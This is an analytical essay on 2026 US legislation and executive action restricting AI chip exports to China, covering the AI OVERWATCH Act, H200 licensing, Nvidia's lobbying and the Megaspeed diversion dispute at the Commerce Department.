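Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The NDAA appeals to sponsors because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, while most separate bills never reach a final vote. Two related measures went in with it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, gives the terms as they stood in early December:

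| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
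| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to align their own rules |

An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened it so that ASML would need American permission instead, which restores some discretion to the package. In July, Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

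The companies tried to repeat their success of the previous year. In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In November the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to pass a "clean" NDAA without measures that would harm the chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

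By then Huang had resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power on Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, and had returned within two weeks. Committees in both chambers were investigating how Commerce had enforced its rules. On December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Scott then opened a hearing with Huang, where he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

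Nvidia's position had apparently shifted as well. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the year before, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment, so it is unclear how far he supported the bill. A day earlier, ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) had described him as "standing firm" on selling to China. Supporting the bill would cost Nvidia less than before, because the company had stopped shipping H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from there, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

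The White House continued to argue that new restrictions were unnecessary. In November the administration blocked China's remote access to the latest chips on its own authority. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said of older Nvidia chips that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", PBS News reported. His answer does not address the aim of the package's supporters, who want rules that the administration cannot later relax on its own, even if he was right about the rules in place that week.

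Public opinion favours the sponsors, though less strongly than Banks has suggested. He said a Reagan Institute survey showed that over 60% of Americans oppose sending China the highest-end chips. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents wanted chip trade policy to prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI over letting American firms sell abroad. Strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips had less support, with 57% in favour and 36% against.

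House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures, and Congress expected to see the combined defence bill within days of Scott's decision. Both chambers would then have to pass it. Trump could veto the whole bill to stop the chip provisions, but when he vetoed a defence bill over other provisions in December 2020, Congress overrode him nine days later.

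## What the results show about discretion

By December 2026, with the defence bill nearly ready for a vote, Trump had been allowing H200 sales for almost a year. His officials had argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers on American products, and that the power to grant or withhold chips would help in negotiations. The White House also claimed to enforce its export rules strictly. There is now some evidence on all three claims, though much of it can be interpreted in more than one way.

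### Do sales keep China reliant on American chips?

Chinese companies have bought few of the chips Trump allowed. Khawam recounts that after the July 2025 reversal, Beijing told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. When Trump approved the H200 in December, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told big technology companies to pause their orders. They later let some companies buy the H200 on conditions that reportedly included buying Chinese chips too.

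By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million AI chips that American exporters had asked to send to China, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But the approval records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not establish that any chips arrived.

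Nvidia's accounts suggest that it sold few H200 chips in China. The company said the May licences had attracted little interest, and Roll Call reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so its H200 sales in China came to less than $1 billion. Even at a low assumed price of $20,000 a chip, that is fewer than 50,000 chips.

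In the third quarter, Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China, about 2% of its revenue. China accounted for about 13% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to the company's annual report. On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia would stop shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). She made the announcement during a political scandal over Nvidia's dealings in Asia, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese customers wanted.

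Beijing may be refusing the chips in order to get better ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Khawam quotes, thinks this is "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese firms are short of computing power and any American chips would help. This fits the sequence of events, since Beijing turned down the H20 and within months Trump offered a chip almost six times as powerful. He may have had other reasons, but Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that waiting would get them better chips.

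Beijing may instead be sincere about self-reliance. Khawam also quotes Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said in January 2026 that the country would pursue "independent innovation" even if it imported Nvidia chips, and that it would import them "to catch up better". On this view, China will use American chips only until it can make enough of its own.

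How soon that could happen depends on Huawei and the factories that supply it. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Khawam estimated in March 2026 that the nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents the January rule would allow were roughly twice the expected output of all Chinese factories that year, adjusted for quality. That implies Chinese production of about 450,000 H200-equivalents. These figures count different things, and the 600,000 is only a plan, but they suggest that output is growing from a low base and remains far below the 3.4 million chips that exporters wanted to send.

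The two explanations are compatible, since a government can hold out for better chips while it builds up its own industry. Under either one, the reported condition that buyers also take Chinese chips is a problem for the administration. If Beijing enforces it, an H200 sale also brings an order to a Chinese chipmaker, so the policy does not deny Huawei revenue in the way its defenders hoped.

However, Nvidia's sales figures understate how much Chinese developers still rely on its hardware. Roll Call reports that advanced chips have reached China through third countries. According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged at the December hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Other Chinese firms rent time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. None of this appears in Nvidia's H200 revenue from China.

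A fair test would be what Alibaba and Tencent order when Beijing leaves the choice to them and the American licences look secure. Large H200 orders would support the administration's argument that selling chips to China preserves its reliance on American ones. That argument would be much weaker if the companies kept choosing Ascend chips at similar prices.

Executive discretion makes the American half of that test hard to run. Khawam says one reason Beijing hesitates is that it is reluctant to depend on a supply that Washington has shown it is willing to cut off. Trump banned the H20 and restored it within three months, so a Chinese company has good reason to doubt that a licence granted this year will still be honoured next year. If the aim is to make China rely on American chips, a law that guaranteed H200 sales for several years might work better than letting the president stop them at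 any time.

### Do flexible controls bring leverage?

The best case for leverage comes from the summer of 2025. China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets that April in response to Trump's tariffs, and American manufacturers were running short. China then agreed to resume licensing them, the United States withdrew its new controls on chip-design software, and Nvidia got its H20 licences. Lutnick publicly linked the H20 to the magnets, and Bessent told Bloomberg in July that the H20 controls had been a "negotiating chip" in the Geneva and London talks. A law against H20 sales would have ruled out the exchange that both cabinet members described.

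The effect of the H20 licences themselves is less clear. Chinese customs data show that magnet exports more than doubled in June, the month before Nvidia said it would resume sales. The administration may have granted the licences in return for a promise China had already begun to keep, or one it would have kept without them. The United States also regained only the access to magnets it had before April. That access was valuable, but the administration gave up a security control in the exchange.

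In the autumn BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much broader controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, both governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year. Defenders of discretion can point out that BIS had a rule it could suspend at once, and that China suspended damaging controls in return. But China appears to have announced those controls partly because of the BIS rule, so the rule may have helped create the problem that its suspension solved. The bargain also covered blacklisted companies in general, so it provides little evidence about the value of chips in negotiations.

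The H200 approval in December is harder to defend as a bargain. In his announcement, Trump mentioned a payment to the United States and Xi's positive response, but no commitment from China. Beijing then told companies to hold off buying the chips. If China gave something in private, Trump did not take credit for it, though he had an obvious chance to.

The timing of the 2026 licences is also consistent with a bargain. BIS's recorded approvals run to May, when officials were preparing for a trip to China, and Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. But diplomatic meetings are frequent, so a licence granted before one may be a concession, a gesture or a coincidence. It counts as leverage only if China did something in return that it would otherwise have refused to do.

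There is also some evidence that China gained leverage over American enforcement. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports an Oval Office meeting on November 5, 2026, about companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. According to its sources, Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that a crackdown "will start a trade war with China", and the other officials replied that China was already doing what he feared. If this account is right, Lutnick was judging a security measure by how Beijing would react. A president who can trade export controls for magnets has to expect China to ask for weak enforcement too.

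The reversals did harm beyond leaving Nvidia with unsold stock. Earlier administrations had maintained that national security export controls were not negotiable, and Khawam argues that blocking H20 exports and then allowing them again gave Beijing a tactical opening.

Judging how much all this was worth would require a negotiating record that shows what China offered before the H20 came up, what it added afterwards, and whether it kept its side of the deal once the licences were issued. Customs figures allow a partial check on magnet shipments. On present evidence, discretion helped the administration get out of a shortage in 2025, but the larger concession on the H200 has brought no visible return.

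### Does the executive enforce its own rules?

In September 2026, responding to Senate Democrats who accused Trump of bargaining the controls away, White House spokesman Kush Desai told Roll Call that the administration had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Within two months, the administration was in a public dispute over why the Commerce Department had not acted against one company.

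That company was Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that rented out Nvidia computing power. On November 23 BIS filed a rule adding it and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with the law, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

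Ten days before the listing, Bessent said on CNBC that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the U.S. Trade Representative had favoured it "for months, but Commerce has the pen". Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, notes that Bessent did not deny reports of tension with Lutnick. Bessent had an interest in shifting blame, but a cabinet member has still said on the record that other departments wanted action and Commerce had not taken it.

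The explanation for the delay comes from six unnamed officials cited in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). They say Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and again on November 5, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted. After the November decision, they say, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". Curi and Caputo also report that officials had been pressing Commerce about Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025, and cite a New York Times report that Kessler stopped an investigation into the company after Nvidia intervened. Commerce's spokeswoman, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations.

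The sources' own account allows a kinder interpretation, because an official complained that Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone to change his mind. If Lutnick succeeded, he was carrying out the president's latest decision, and his colleagues were angry because they had lost an argument. If he failed and delayed anyway, a cabinet secretary overrode the president, which would be a serious problem for the claim that discretion puts these decisions in the president's hands.

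Bessent's remark about the pen also doesn't quite match the written rules. The End-User Review Committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a majority can add a company, so Commerce has no formal veto. But Commerce chairs the committee, and a listing takes effect only after BIS, which is part of Commerce, publishes the rule. The committee's voting record would show whether the other departments ever forced a vote on Megaspeed and, if they did, how long Commerce waited to act on the result.

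Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Nvidia's general counsel had testified in private that Commerce gave him direct access to shape export rules before it issued them. Kim added that the lawyer had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). This is Kim's summary of closed testimony, and he supports tighter controls. Agencies often consult the companies they regulate, which know the products best. Sharing drafts with Chinese buyers would be much harder to justify, because it could give them time to stock up or rearrange their purchases before a rule took effect. Since ECRA lets BIS skip public comment, Nvidia's critics may have had no similar chance to see the drafts.

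None of this establishes that Nvidia broke the law. Huang told senators that the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, as Newsweek reported in December. That statement does not clear Megaspeed, and Commerce could have neglected enforcement even if Nvidia committed no crime.

The White House can point to strict controls that Congress could not have imposed so quickly. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote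 Access* (2026). But BIS had the same powers a year earlier, when officials were allegedly already pressing it about Megaspeed, and it used them only after the affair had become public. "The most rigorous export control regime in modern history" would need prompt action as well as strict rules.

Lutnick is due to answer questions under oath on December 17. After he backed out of an earlier appearance before the Senate Banking Committee, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to subpoena him, according to Newsday's *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). On December 3 the committee authorised Scott, by a voice vote with no audible opposition, to issue a subpoena if Lutnick fails to appear. His testimony will be most useful if senators can check it against any written order from Trump, the committee's votes on Megaspeed, and the file of the investigation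 that Kessler is said to have stopped.

### Would a statute have changed the outcome?

A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would probably have made little difference to Megaspeed. The company was in Singapore, and diverting controlled chips to China without a licence was already illegal. BIS would have enforced the ban with the same staff and under the same secretary. A 30-day congressional review would not have caught the delay either, because it applies when the executive approves a licence, and the complaint here is that Commerce failed to act.

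Review could have made more difference to the H200 licences. Khawam explains that with arms sales, most of the useful oversight happens before formal notice. The State Department tells committee staff about a proposed sale in confidence, and they usually have 20 to 40 days to ask for classified briefings and examine the buyer. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally holds off. A similar practice for chips would have shown Congress the Tencent and Alibaba licences before BIS approved them. Instead, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the details public six months after the last recorded approval. Review before approval would still have missed some warning signs, because the Pentagon added a few of the buyers to its list of Chinese military companies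 only after their licences were approved.

Congress could also make enforcement depend less on what BIS chooses to investigate. The chip-tracking bill now attached to the defence package would require exporters to report chips that leave their authorised location. Nvidia has taken a partial step voluntarily. Faisal reports that it will require cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track processors for government audits. Tracking would give officials better evidence of diversion, but Commerce would still have to act on it.

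The Megaspeed allegations call for a different kind of law, one that limits delay. Congress could require Commerce to decide within a fixed number of days when another department asks it to put a company on the Entity List, and to send the relevant committees written reasons if it refuses. Commerce would still judge the evidence and could still refuse. Under such a law, Congress would have known about the disagreement over Megaspeed long before Bessent described it on television.
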